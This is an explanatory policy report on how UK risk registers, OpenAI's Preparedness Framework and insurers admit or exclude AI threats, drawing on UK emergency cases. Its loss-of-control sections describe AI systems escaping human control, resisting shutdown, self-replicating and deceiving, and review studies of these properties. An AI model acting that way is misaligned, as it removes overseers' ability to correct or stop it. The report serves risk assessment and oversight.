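# How risk registers, AI safety frameworks and insurers decide which AI threats are too speculative to include

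## What it means to include or exclude a threat

A risk register is a list of dangers that an organisation or government has agreed to assess and prepare for, each with an owner responsible for it. Britain has published a national one since 2008. Companies that build the most advanced AI models keep a comparable list in a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks the company tests its models for and what it does when a model reaches a set level. Twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. Insurers keep no single list, but they include or exclude dangers through the wording of their policies.

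Nobody can prepare for everything, so the people who draw up lists of threats apply admission tests, which are conditions a threat must meet to be included. These tests are unusually hard to apply to AI. Some harms from AI, such as fraud, have already happened many times. The evidence for others, such as an AI system that its makers can no longer shut down, comes from theory and laboratory experiments. People who decline to prepare for these threats often call them speculative, a word that covers several different objections, each of which takes different evidence to answer.

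### What inclusion sets in motion

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, ranging from river flooding to the disruption of satellites. Each has a lead department. The Treasury, for example, leads on disruption to financial services. *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) requires the lead department to watch for changes in the risk, assess it, try to prevent or reduce it, write and rehearse plans, coordinate the response and manage the recovery. Ministers answer to Parliament for how their departments perform. In its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government (2025) restated that it plans, through a lead department, for every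 risk in the classified assessment.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, takes on different duties for the threats it includes. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each category, the company describes how severe harm could occur, tests its models and sets two thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs them during development, and OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

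In August 2026 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It reached that conclusion within days of the internal test results. If the company had not tracked cybersecurity as a category, it would have had no threshold to compare Astra against and no commitment that others could hold it to.

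When an insurer includes a threat in a policy, it takes a premium and promises to pay if a loss of the agreed kind occurs. It does not have to prevent the loss, but it has to price it beforehand and hold money against it. In the European Union and Britain, insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. An insurer can exclude a threat by writing an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. The customer then bears that loss or finds cover elsewhere.

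### Included, watched or left out

The people who keep a list of threats can include a threat with duties attached, watch or study it without taking on those duties, or leave it out.

OpenAI monitors what it calls research categories, including a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. The company has committed to working out more precisely how this ability could cause harm and how to measure it, but it has not yet set thresholds and required safeguards for it, as it has for its tracked categories.

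British officials separate acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that do gradual damage. Britain's risk register scores only acute risks. AI is one of 26 chronic risks covered in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025). Its AI entry contains evidence, vulnerabilities, possible futures and examples of mitigation, but no score for likelihood or impact, and the government warns that the mitigations may not represent current policy. The two categories are not fully separate, since departments responsible for acute risks must show at every update how chronic risks such as AI make them worse.

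Exclusion is harder to observe than inclusion. The British government keeps a few sensitive risks out of the public register while still assessing them in secret, so a threat's absence from the register does not prove neglect. General preparations may also help with a threat that was left out. In its *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, the UK Government explained that it picks a representative range of risks rather than trying to capture every one, and plans for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. A hospital generator, for example, works whatever caused the power cut. But an omitted threat still lacks an owner, a scenario of its own and any measure aimed at its particular cause. For an AI threat, the lack of such measures may be the largest gap, because a generator does nothing to keep a dangerous model from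 being built or stolen.

An insurance policy can cover a threat it doesn't mention. If the policy is broadly worded, it may cover a loss from AI that neither party had in mind when they signed, which is one reason insurers write exclusions.

### The tests that recur

Seven tests turn up again and again, under various names.

| Test | The question behind it |
|---|---|
| Causal pathway | Can anyone describe how the harm would come about? |
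| Likelihood | How probable is it? |
| Severity | Would the harm be large enough to belong on this list? |
| Measurability | Can anyone test how near the danger is? |
| Novelty | Does it add to dangers that existed already? |
| Time horizon | Could it happen within the period that the list covers? |
| Type of event | Is the harm sudden, gradual or impossible to undo? |

Few lists use all seven criteria. British officials rely on likelihood, severity and type of event, and look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts. OpenAI's conditions for a tracked category include measurability and novelty, but they require only a plausible pathway to severe harm, with no minimum probability. Insurers rely heavily on likelihood and severity because they have to set a price.

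Two lists may use the same test but set very different thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's later *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it wrote to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people would meet the second framework's threshold for deaths but not the first's.

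Likelihood and severity also have to be scored for a specific version of a threat. A flood can mean a wet street or a submerged city, and the two have very different likelihoods. British officials score the reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of a risk after highly unlikely versions are excluded. They use it for planning, and the UK Government stresses in *About the National Risk Register* that it is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen. For river flooding, the scenario is two weeks of flooding in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. The likelihood score applies only to that scenario.

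The choice of scenario therefore decides much of what is included before anyone applies a test. If people worry about a danger mainly because of its extreme form, leaving out the extreme scenarios may put a version on the register that is easy to score but has little to do with that worry.

AI companies start from a threat model, a step-by-step account of who or what could cause a harm, by what means, and with what result. In rough outline, one of OpenAI's begins with a person who has only basic technical training and wants to make a known biological weapon. An AI model gives that person far more help than the tools of 2021 could. More such people then succeed, and biological attacks become more likely and more frequent. The middle step is the one testers can examine, by checking how much the model helps a novice.

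### Four meanings of "speculative"

Someone who calls a threat speculative may mean that it is improbable. Improbability alone is a weak reason to leave a threat off a register, since registers exist largely for improbable events. The UK Government describes a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic, and lists it among the most significant risks the country faces.

People may call a threat speculative because nobody can give a defensible estimate of its probability, even if they don't think it improbable. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* concluded that traditional probability-based assessments work less well for systemic, enduring risks, and used scenarios and workshops instead. It assessed climate change in the same way, though hardly anyone in government thinks climate change is improbable.

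A threat can also lack precedent. "Disease X" is the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has yet identified, so it has no history of its own. British officials still give it a 5–25% chance, because they can reason from other pandemics. Some AI threats have no comparable past events to reason from.

Finally, a threat may be speculative because no instrument yet exists to detect it. Bengio and colleagues use the word in close to this sense when they call it highly speculative that heavy reliance on AI could wear down human judgement across whole societies, and note that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such an effect. Being unable to detect a threat is different from being unable to estimate its probability. A laboratory may be able to measure quite precisely what a model can do and still not know how likely anyone is to use it to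 cause a disaster.

A catastrophic attack with AI-assisted weapons or cyber tools shows that the four do not always occur together. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged the chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, to be above 10%, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. These experts did not think the threat improbable, and they were willing to quantify it, though their figure rests on judgement rather than a count of past cases. Companies can measure at least part of the threat, as OpenAI did with Astra. But it has no precedent, because no AI-assisted attack has done harm on that scale.

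The right response depends on why a threat is considered speculative. If it seems improbable, a new estimate can answer the objection. If it seems unmeasurable, a better test can. If it lacks a precedent, only an event or a near miss can supply one. If no one can produce a defensible number, more data of the same kind may not help, and whoever keeps the list has to decide whether to include threats on some other ground.

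### The case of loss of control

Loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it, is among the AI threats most often called speculative. Some of the disagreement about it is over its definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the system must operate outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

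Under the looser wording, a software agent that ignored its stop command for an afternoon might count, but it would probably not be severe enough to include. Severity is hardly in doubt under the stricter wording, where the difficulty is finding precedents and measuring the threat.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as deception and self-preservation. They asked whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall judgement was "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence supports the concern but has serious limitations. This rating is not a probability, and they say explicitly that it does not mean the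 risk is unlikely.

Uuk and colleagues use "speculative" only for evidence that is very weak or conflicting. Autonomous replication, a model's ability to make and maintain copies of itself, got that label because the only two studies had conflicting results. They concede that the grading is coarse. A study that finds a behaviour in an artificial setting can receive the same label as one that finds nothing. They also looked only at models available up to mid-2025, so the grades are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

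Their more lasting point is that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should give a model a real chance to escape just to find out whether it would. If so, "not yet measurable" is too hopeful a description of some threats, and anyone who waits for realistic test results before adding them to a list may still be waiting when the harm occurs.

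### Two possible errors

Any set of tests will sometimes give the wrong answer. If it leaves out a real threat, no department owns that threat, no company tests for it and no insurer has set money aside. If it includes a threat that never comes, people spend money and attention guarding against it, perhaps at the expense of dangers with better evidence behind them. Uuk and colleagues observe that a society which tried to mitigate every imaginable risk would exhaust its resources. Policymakers face a version of this choice that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data risks leaving society exposed.

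Wrongly including a threat and wrongly excluding one are both hard to recognise, even afterwards. Suppose officials correctly put the chance of some disaster at 4% over five years. In 24 out of 25 such periods it will not happen, and the preparations will look wasted even though the estimate was sound. Preparation may also work so well that the threat it stopped seems never to have existed. A mistaken omission is easier to see once the harm occurs, but a single disaster does not prove that the people who left it off the list judged badly given what they knew.

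If the evidence stays the same, a stricter test for including threats produces fewer false alarms but misses more real threats. Better evidence can reduce both errors, and OpenAI says it keeps research categories in order to look for it.

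## Volcanic ash, swine flu and Covid-19 in Britain's risk assessments

Britain has made both kinds of error, or come close to it, in three emergencies since 2009. Ash from an Icelandic volcano closed the country's airspace a year after the government had taken that kind of disruption off its list of risks. Swine flu killed far fewer people than the worst case officials had announced. Covid-19, caused by a coronavirus, later became a pandemic on a scale officials had planned for only with influenza.

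For most of this period, the register was based on a classified document called the National Risk Assessment. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government, drew it up to cover risks over the next five years. Outsiders rarely learn how officials choose which risks to include, but they know more about these three cases because a parliamentary committee examined volcanic ash and swine flu, and a public inquiry examined Covid-19.

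### The ash risk dropped in 2009

The assessment included disruption to aviation from natural hazards until 2009, when the government removed it. In April 2010 the volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted, and its ash stopped flights over Britain and much of Europe for about a week. The disruption cost the British economy hundreds of millions of pounds, according to UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011), a summary of an inquiry by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. IFSEC Global, a security trade publication, puts the cost to the European Union at between 5 and 10 billion euros.

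The committee's inquiry covered four kinds of emergency. It drew on 32 witnesses and more than 40 written submissions (LSE, *Government's attitude to scientific advice is that it is something to reach*, 2011), but the MPs never found out why the ash risk had been dropped. "No explanation was provided", they wrote (quoted in Smulian, *Scientific advice 'absent from emergency planning'*, 2011). Six months later Andrew Miller, who chaired the committee, told MPs that he had found nobody who would admit responsibility (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 15th Sep 2011*, 2011). When the committee asked Lord Adonis, Transport Secretary during the crisis, why Britain had been so unprepared, he said that was a question for the Civil Aviation Authority, according to SASIG (2010), an aviation group of local councils. So nobody outside government can say which admission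 test the risk failed, or whether officials applied one.

The government's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, had no formal role in approving the risk assessment. Earth scientists had the relevant knowledge, and some said they had been warning the government about Icelandic eruptions for years, according to the Geological Society's *Submission to House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010). The danger to aircraft was also known, since a British Airways flight had narrowly escaped disaster after an Indonesian eruption in 1982. Sue Loughlin, head of volcanology at the British Geological Survey, told the committee that the 2010 Icelandic eruption "wasn't particularly a surprise to the volcanology community". Beddington conceded, in the BBC News story *Emergency plans 'need scientists'*, that ash probably should have been included, given how often Iceland's volcanoes erupt.

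A later estimate supports him. The UK government's *Transport hazard summary volcanic eruptions* cites research that puts the chance of an ash plume over northern Europe at 20% in any ten years, or about 11% over the assessment's five-year horizon. Officials at the time put the chance of an influenza pandemic, their highest-rated risk, at about 3% a year, or 14% over five years. The two threats differed enormously in severity, but it would have been hard to justify keeping the pandemic and dropping the ash plume on likelihood alone.

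Volcanic risk returned in the 2011 assessment as two entries: an ash-rich eruption like that of 2010, and a rarer, gas-rich eruption that could bring toxic gases to ground level as well as to flight altitude. Both were made public in the 2012 register, along with severe space weather, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Main Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012). The gas-rich scenario was modelled on the Laki eruption of 1783–84, and The Herald reported that it ranked among Britain's three highest-priority natural hazards. Historians already knew about Laki, but it took the much smaller 2010 eruption to get that kind of event onto the list.

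It is less clear how much the removal contributed to the chaos. The risk had been on the assessment before 2009, yet when the ash arrived nobody had settled how much of it an aircraft could safely fly through. Pilots had little guidance beyond an instruction to avoid visible ash. Regulators worked out safe limits during and after the crisis, and had more specific guidance ready when another Icelandic volcano disrupted flights in May 2011. Companies were also poorly prepared. Half of those hit hard by the airspace closure had not listed the risk, and the others had generally planned for a closure of a week at most.

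### Swine flu and the figure of 65,000

During the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10, people argued over how severe a pandemic officials should describe in Britain's risk assessments. Nobody disputed that pandemic influenza belonged in them.

After a briefing by the chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, on 16 July 2009, newspapers reported that swine flu could kill 65,000 people in Britain. About 30 had died by then, and 460 had died by the time the pandemic ended in April 2010, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*. That total leaves out the winter of 2010–11, when the virus returned. Science in Parliament (2011) gives 474 deaths for the summer and autumn of 2009 and says even more people died in the later winter outbreak. Even with those deaths, the toll stayed far below the worst case of 65,000.

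The 65,000 figure came from multiplying the population by the share of people who would fall ill and the share of those who would then die. The BBC's *Fergus's Medical Files* (2009) set out the government's planning range. If 5% of people caught the virus and 0.1% of them died, there would be about 3,100 deaths. The top of the range assumed that 0.35% of patients would die, and 65,000 deaths at that rate implies that roughly 30% of the population would catch the virus. A few tenths of a percentage point in the assumed fatality rate therefore changed the estimate by tens of thousands of deaths.

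In July nobody knew that rate. Calculating it required blood tests showing how many people had caught the virus, including those with symptoms too mild to report. Researchers did not have such data until September, after the first wave, according to Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths*. Before then they mostly divided deaths by the cases doctors had noticed, which tends to make a disease look deadlier than it is.

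The committee objected mainly to the name "reasonable worst case", which people take to mean something likely to happen. The MPs wanted ministers to talk about the most probable scenario instead. Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, agreed that a most likely case might work better in public but defended the worst case as essential for planning. His defence was reasonable, because the government's own definition said that most pandemics would fall short of the worst case. One mild pandemic therefore can't show that the figure was too high.

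Donaldson gave the public figures that he did not believe. He told the committee that his own rough calculation had suggested "no more than a thousand deaths", but that he could hardly dissent from the figure the scientists had agreed. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who worked on the estimates, said that new worst cases took three to four weeks to get through government approval. The modellers had therefore already revised the figures by the time the public heard them.

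Miller told the committee of MPs that planners had assumed 2% of those infected would die, based on the 1918 pandemic. Bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but the committee heard that the National Health Service could not plan for anything like that. According to Parallel Parliament, Miller was concerned that the choice had depended on how much to spend on planning rather than on the best available evidence. There may have been good reasons to set aside a 60% death rate, such as doubt that so lethal a virus would spread easily between people, but the health service's ability to cope has no bearing on how likely such a virus is.

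Swine flu is therefore a poor example of a threat wrongly included. The 65,000 figure also cannot have caused the largest purchases that MPs described. By mid-May, two months before Donaldson's briefing, ministers had already announced a bigger stockpile of antiviral drugs and agreed to buy 90 million doses of vaccine.

### A new disease expected to kill 200 people

Pandemic influenza remained at the top of Britain's risk assessments until Covid-19 arrived. Officials also assessed the risk of a new infectious disease, but as a much smaller event. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, compares the two scenarios across three editions of the assessment.

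| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from a new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

A figure of "up to 100" deaths from a new disease has circulated widely since the pandemic. The numbers in the inquiry's comparison are higher, but the difference is tiny compared with a death toll that eventually passed 200,000.

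Officials derived the influenza figure from past pandemics. The *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) assumed that up to half the population would have symptoms and up to 2.5% of those with symptoms would die. For 60 million people, that comes to 750,000 deaths. In the 2016 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released, officials warned that combining the two high figures could mislead because they were unlikely to occur together. They still used the total for national planning, but told local planners to prepare for up to 300,000 deaths.

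The assessments estimated the likelihood of a pandemic by counting past ones. The 2019 assessment, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), lists four influenza pandemics in a hundred years and arrives at a risk of 3–4% a year. But if pandemics occur at random, four in a century is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10% a year.

Officials had even less to go on for a new disease, and how they handled this is relevant to any threat that is hard to estimate. In 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, an expert group, advised the Department of Health that another new disease was likely to emerge, but that the committee could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department then based its scenario entirely on SARS, a coronavirus that had spread to several countries in 2002–03 before health workers contained it. The assessment ended up with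 a small number even though the experts had declined to give one, so readers would have thought that officials had measured the threat and found it minor.

Officials had also calculated the two death tolls on different assumptions. For influenza, they left out the effect of any countermeasures because they thought nobody could predict how well these would work. For a new disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. This difference explains part of the gap between the 820,000 deaths estimated for influenza and the 200 for a new disease. The inquiry found that the assessments did not always state such assumptions.

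A scenario had to pass a likelihood threshold and represent the consequences that planners should expect. Officials assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything, and that her unit lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. Britain's approach was to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly to whatever happened.

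That approach can work if the capabilities suit the new threat. Planners for influenza had concentrated on coping with mass illness and had given little thought to stopping it from spreading, so Britain entered 2020 without the means for large-scale testing and contact tracing. Officials also had not assessed what a lockdown might do to the economy, which shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown they imposed.

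The coronaviruses that cause SARS and, in the 2010s, MERS had already infected people, so a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable, and the inquiry called its absence from the assessments a "fundamental error". It rejected some witnesses' claim that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. The inquiry accepted that influenza was, and remains, the greatest pandemic risk, but objected that officials had used one scenario to represent all the others. The government has since begun to correct this with more general pandemic scenarios.

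Even the smaller scenario led to less planning than the assessments suggested. From 2008 to 2019, they referred to a national plan for dealing with SARS. When the inquiry asked for it, it received only the interim plans of two public health agencies, and it was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

### Experts, precedent and hindsight

The volcanic ash case is the best evidence that leaving out experts leads to risks being wrongly excluded. The committee recommended that nobody sign off the assessment until the chief scientific adviser was satisfied with it, and the government agreed to involve him more formally and set up an independent scientific advisory group. Those changes did not prevent the coronavirus error. In October 2013 Beddington's successor, Mark Walport, reviewed that year's assessment and recommended that the prime minister approve it, while asking for more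 attention to prevention. Specialists across the Western world agreed that influenza was the greatest danger. The experts on dangerous pathogens had also stated the limits of their knowledge, but the department did not account for those limits when it built its scenario.

Officials misjudged the risk from coronaviruses because they expected all future outbreaks to resemble one that had been contained. With ash, they would have done better to pay more attention to the past. The number of Icelandic eruptions was a reason to keep the risk, and the Laki eruption was a reason to add a worse one. A past event is good evidence that something can happen but much weaker evidence of how bad the next one will be, particularly when there has been only one.

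These cases support only limited generalisation, because people investigated them after something had gone wrong. Committees don't hold hearings on risks that officials left out and that never occurred. One pre-2019 edition of the register, available from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), names several risks that officials had considered and excluded, including significant asteroid strikes and significant earthquakes in Britain. Neither has happened since, and those decisions may have been sound. A researcher would need a list of all the threats that officials considered, with the reasons for each decision, to work out how often the tests fail, and most of that material is secret.

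The same problem affects the warnings. The volcanologists were right, but nobody has counted how many other specialists warned the government about other dangers in 2009, or how many of those dangers never materialised. Miller said he received letters about threats that did not fit the laws of physics as he understood them, and guessed that ministers did too. Officials had to judge which warnings were sound before they knew which dangers would occur.

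All three threats also had precedents. In 2009 officials could already have cited the British Airways flight of 1982 as evidence that ash could ground aircraft, and SARS as evidence that a coronavirus could spread between countries. The three cases therefore offer little guidance on threats without precedent.

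## AI in the UK National Risk Register

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied in a written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science department included loss-of-control scenarios in its own AI risk register. He did not say whether the next National Risk Register would include them. Whether his reply gives a good reason to leave them out depends on how the government chooses risks for the register.

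### How a risk gets its score

Officials first consult experts inside and outside government about which risks to include. A department takes responsibility for each risk, works with specialists on a reasonable worst-case scenario, and estimates how likely that scenario is and how much harm it would do. Independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts then review the result, as the Cabinet Office explains in its progress report *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). For the assessment it finished in autumn 2022, the government used 25,000 pieces of data and consulted hundreds of experts, according to its *National Risk Register* (2023).

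People outside this process can lobby for a risk to be included. In *Calling for changes to the national risk register*, Siân Berry (2026) describes how she and three other MPs wrote to a minister and the chairs of two parliamentary committees. They wanted the register to cover risks from Britain's lack of digital sovereignty, or control over the technology it depends on.

For a flood or an industrial accident, the department estimates likelihood from data, modelling and expert judgement. For a terrorist or cyber attack, officials assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three into one percentage. Both kinds of risk go on the same scale from 1 to 5, but the percentage covers five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. The yearly figures below are calculated from the 2026 bands, assuming the chance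 is the same every year.

| Score | Chance within the window | Yearly chance, accidents and hazards | Yearly chance, malicious acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 25% | above 5.6% | above 13.4% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | below 0.2% | below 0.04% | below 0.1% |

The government uses one scale so that planners can compare risks, but the comparison is only approximate because some risks are assessed over five years and others over two. A flood with a 2% chance each year has almost a 10% chance over five years, and scores 4. A terrorist attack with the same yearly chance has about a 4% chance over two years, and scores 3.

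The register's probability labels can also mislead. The UK Government's guide to the 2026 edition describes a 5–25% chance of a pandemic as "High", while the standard scale used by British intelligence analysts labels the same range "highly unlikely".

The top likelihood band, 5, starts at 25% because the government designed the scale for rare events. The scale is little use for harms that are already happening, such as AI-assisted fraud, which would always score 5 whether it was growing or shrinking.

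Officials score impact across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security, and the most severe consequences largely determine the overall score. In the 2026 edition, a "moderate" impact can mean up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

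### From two years to five

In 2019 officials assessed every risk over the same two-year horizon. They changed this after what the government called the most substantial review of the classified assessment since it began. The Royal Academy of Engineering challenged the method, and officials also drew on a House of Lords committee's inquiry into risk planning, which reported in 2021. The UK Government credits both in the 2023 register but does not link either to a particular change.

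The review lengthened the assessment window to five years for accidents and natural hazards because officials judged that they could assess these confidently further ahead. It kept the window at two years for malicious acts, which the government now says can change much more quickly. Officials also removed chronic risks and added a measure of damage to the government's own ability to deliver services, a lesson from Covid-19.

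A longer assessment window matters most for a risk that is still growing. Suppose an accident is practically impossible for the next two years and has a 2% chance of happening in each year after that. It would score 1 for likelihood over two years, if it were scored at all. Its chance over five years is about 6%, which would score 4, the same as a pandemic.

The longer window is also harder to use for AI. In the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, the UK Government wrote that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. If that pace held for five years, which it may not, computing power would double 15 to 20 times and grow at least 30,000-fold. Officials would have little basis for predicting what AI systems could do by then. The government's reasoning about malicious acts implies that a threat changing this fast should be assessed over two years, but a danger that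 is still building up is easiest to miss in that shorter window.

It isn't obvious which method officials would use to assess loss of control. If they treated it as an accident, they would look for data and models of past failures. If they treated the AI system as something like an attacker, they would assess its capability and the vulnerability of its targets, and testers can at least partly measure both. But they would also have to assess its intent, and much of the disagreement among experts is about whether AI systems have or will develop goals that conflict with people's.

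### AI in the 2023 and 2025 editions

The 2023 register's matrix contained 63 risks, up from 38 in 2020, according to the trade publication Professional Security. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, mentioned in the foreword that AI was bringing risks as well as opportunities, but none of the risk summaries that followed was about AI.

The government left chronic risks out of the register mainly because officials thought a list of discrete events would be most usable for the emergency planners it is written for, such as local councils, the emergency services and companies that run power grids. Long-term challenges needed a separate process, which the government was still setting up.

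According to Jarvis, the government referred to AI as a chronic risk in its January 2025 update to the register. The separate process produced its first results, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, that July. Officials from the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science gathered evidence on each risk, ran workshops about possible futures, and mapped how chronic and acute risks could affect one another.

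The National Risk Register's entry on AI concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It covers biased decisions, deliberately corrupted training data, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, lost jobs and tax revenue, inequality and energy use. It lists an AI arms race between countries among the longer-term uncertainties. The entry does not mention loss of control, and the closest it comes is a remark that rapid advances could outpace safety measures.

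The entry also links AI to acute risks in the register. Someone might use frontier AI to design a biological weapon or carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks. In both cases a person misuses the system, and the entry does not link AI to emergencies that an AI system causes without anyone intending them.

In the same document, the UK Government advises organisations that want to run their own workshops on chronic risks to start with an exercise in which "nothing is rejected as too improbable". This is nearly the opposite of the rule for acute risks, where officials exclude highly unlikely versions of a risk before they begin. Loss of control is missing from the results of the chronic process, although that process might seem more likely than the acute one to include such a threat.

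### What the label "chronic" changes

When a risk is in the classified assessment, a lead department has to plan for it, and the public register describes the capabilities responders would need if it happened. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* creates no comparable duty and is meant to help policymakers and organisations think about the long term. Its examples of measures for AI include the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, and a laboratory for AI security research. These may be valuable, but they are not emergency plans.

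Officials update the register at intervals as their assessments change, but the government called its analysis of chronic risks a snapshot and promised a new one before the end of the current Parliament. The 2025 entry on AI may therefore remain in place for several years.

The two processes connect because departments have to consider chronic risks when they update their acute ones. AI can therefore raise the score of a cyber attack or a biological attack without having an entry of its own. This arrangement is sensible for misuse, because an attack on a water company has much the same victims whether or not the attackers used AI, and the department responsible for water is well placed to plan for it. It works less well for a threat in which AI is the cause, because no existing entry describes that event and no department has to consider how AI affects it.

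### What the 2026 edition added

The government published the current edition on 14 July 2026. It added seven new risks, according to the Cabinet Office's press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), although the release and the official guide name eight between them. Five of the eight are cyber or digital: cyber attacks on data infrastructure, on water infrastructure and on police systems; disruption to data infrastructure; and "digital resilience failure", a large-scale breakdown of IT systems. The other three are interference in democracy, serious disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network.

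The Cabinet Office presented the new cyber risks as a response to increasingly sophisticated and widespread AI. Its guide explains that AI can automate and speed up attacks and let less skilled people carry them out. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the register gives all three new cyber attacks a 5–25% chance over two years and a moderate impact. In the water scenario, an attacker gets into the systems that control a water company's equipment and installs destructive software. The company can no longer monitor or control its equipment, and recovery could take several months.

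The National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* gives some support for taking such scenarios seriously. Britain's cybersecurity agency expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, the same period the register uses to assess malicious risks.

Several of the changes followed real events. Officials based the digital resilience failure risk on the IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. They added the risk of an attack on water systems after reports of attacks on the water sector, and revised the entry on a national power outage after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

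The government also removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies, explaining publicly that Britain now relies less on Russian gas. It gave no public reason for removing volcanic ash in 2009.

None of the additions the government named is a loss-of-control scenario, and the guide still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk.

### The science department's own register

The AI risk register that Jarvis mentioned belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He said it covers the full range of AI risks that could affect Britain, including risks to national security, defence, the economy and society.

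Jarvis's answer shows that somebody in government thought loss of control worth recording. He did not say whether the register was public, how the department decides what goes into it, whether it scores its scenarios, or what anyone has to do about a threat once it is listed. With the main register, an outsider can look up a scenario, see its score and hold a department to its duty to plan. Jarvis's answer doesn't let an outsider do any of this for loss of control.

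That still rules out the simplest explanation for the gap, that officials had never considered the threat. In another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the science department, wrote in March 2026 that the government was preparing for new risks from AI, and that the technology might advance very fast, with "transformative impacts on society and national security". Such rapid change is hard to reconcile with the label "chronic", which the government reserves for gradual damage.

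### Why loss of control has no entry

Low likelihood is a weak explanation for leaving out loss of control, because the published scale has no minimum. Its lowest band covers anything below 0.2%, which for an accident means less than about one chance in 2,500 each year, and a risk in that band can still have an entry. Jarvis also did not claim that loss of control was too improbable.

Officials could still exclude the threat for its likelihood at an earlier stage, when they write the scenario and set aside highly unlikely versions. The published method doesn't define "highly unlikely". It cannot mean 5–25%, as it does for intelligence analysts, because most of the register's likelihood scale lies below 25%. Officials could therefore decide that every version of loss of control bad enough to matter nationally was too far-fetched to use, and outsiders would not see the decision.

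The reason Jarvis came closest to giving is the split between acute and chronic risks. That split explains why the register has no entry for AI in general, just as it has none for climate change. But it does have entries for acute consequences of climate change, including heatwaves, droughts and three kinds of flooding. Similarly, an incident in which an AI system escaped its operators and disrupted hospitals or payment systems would be a consequence of AI that fits the government's definition of an acute risk.

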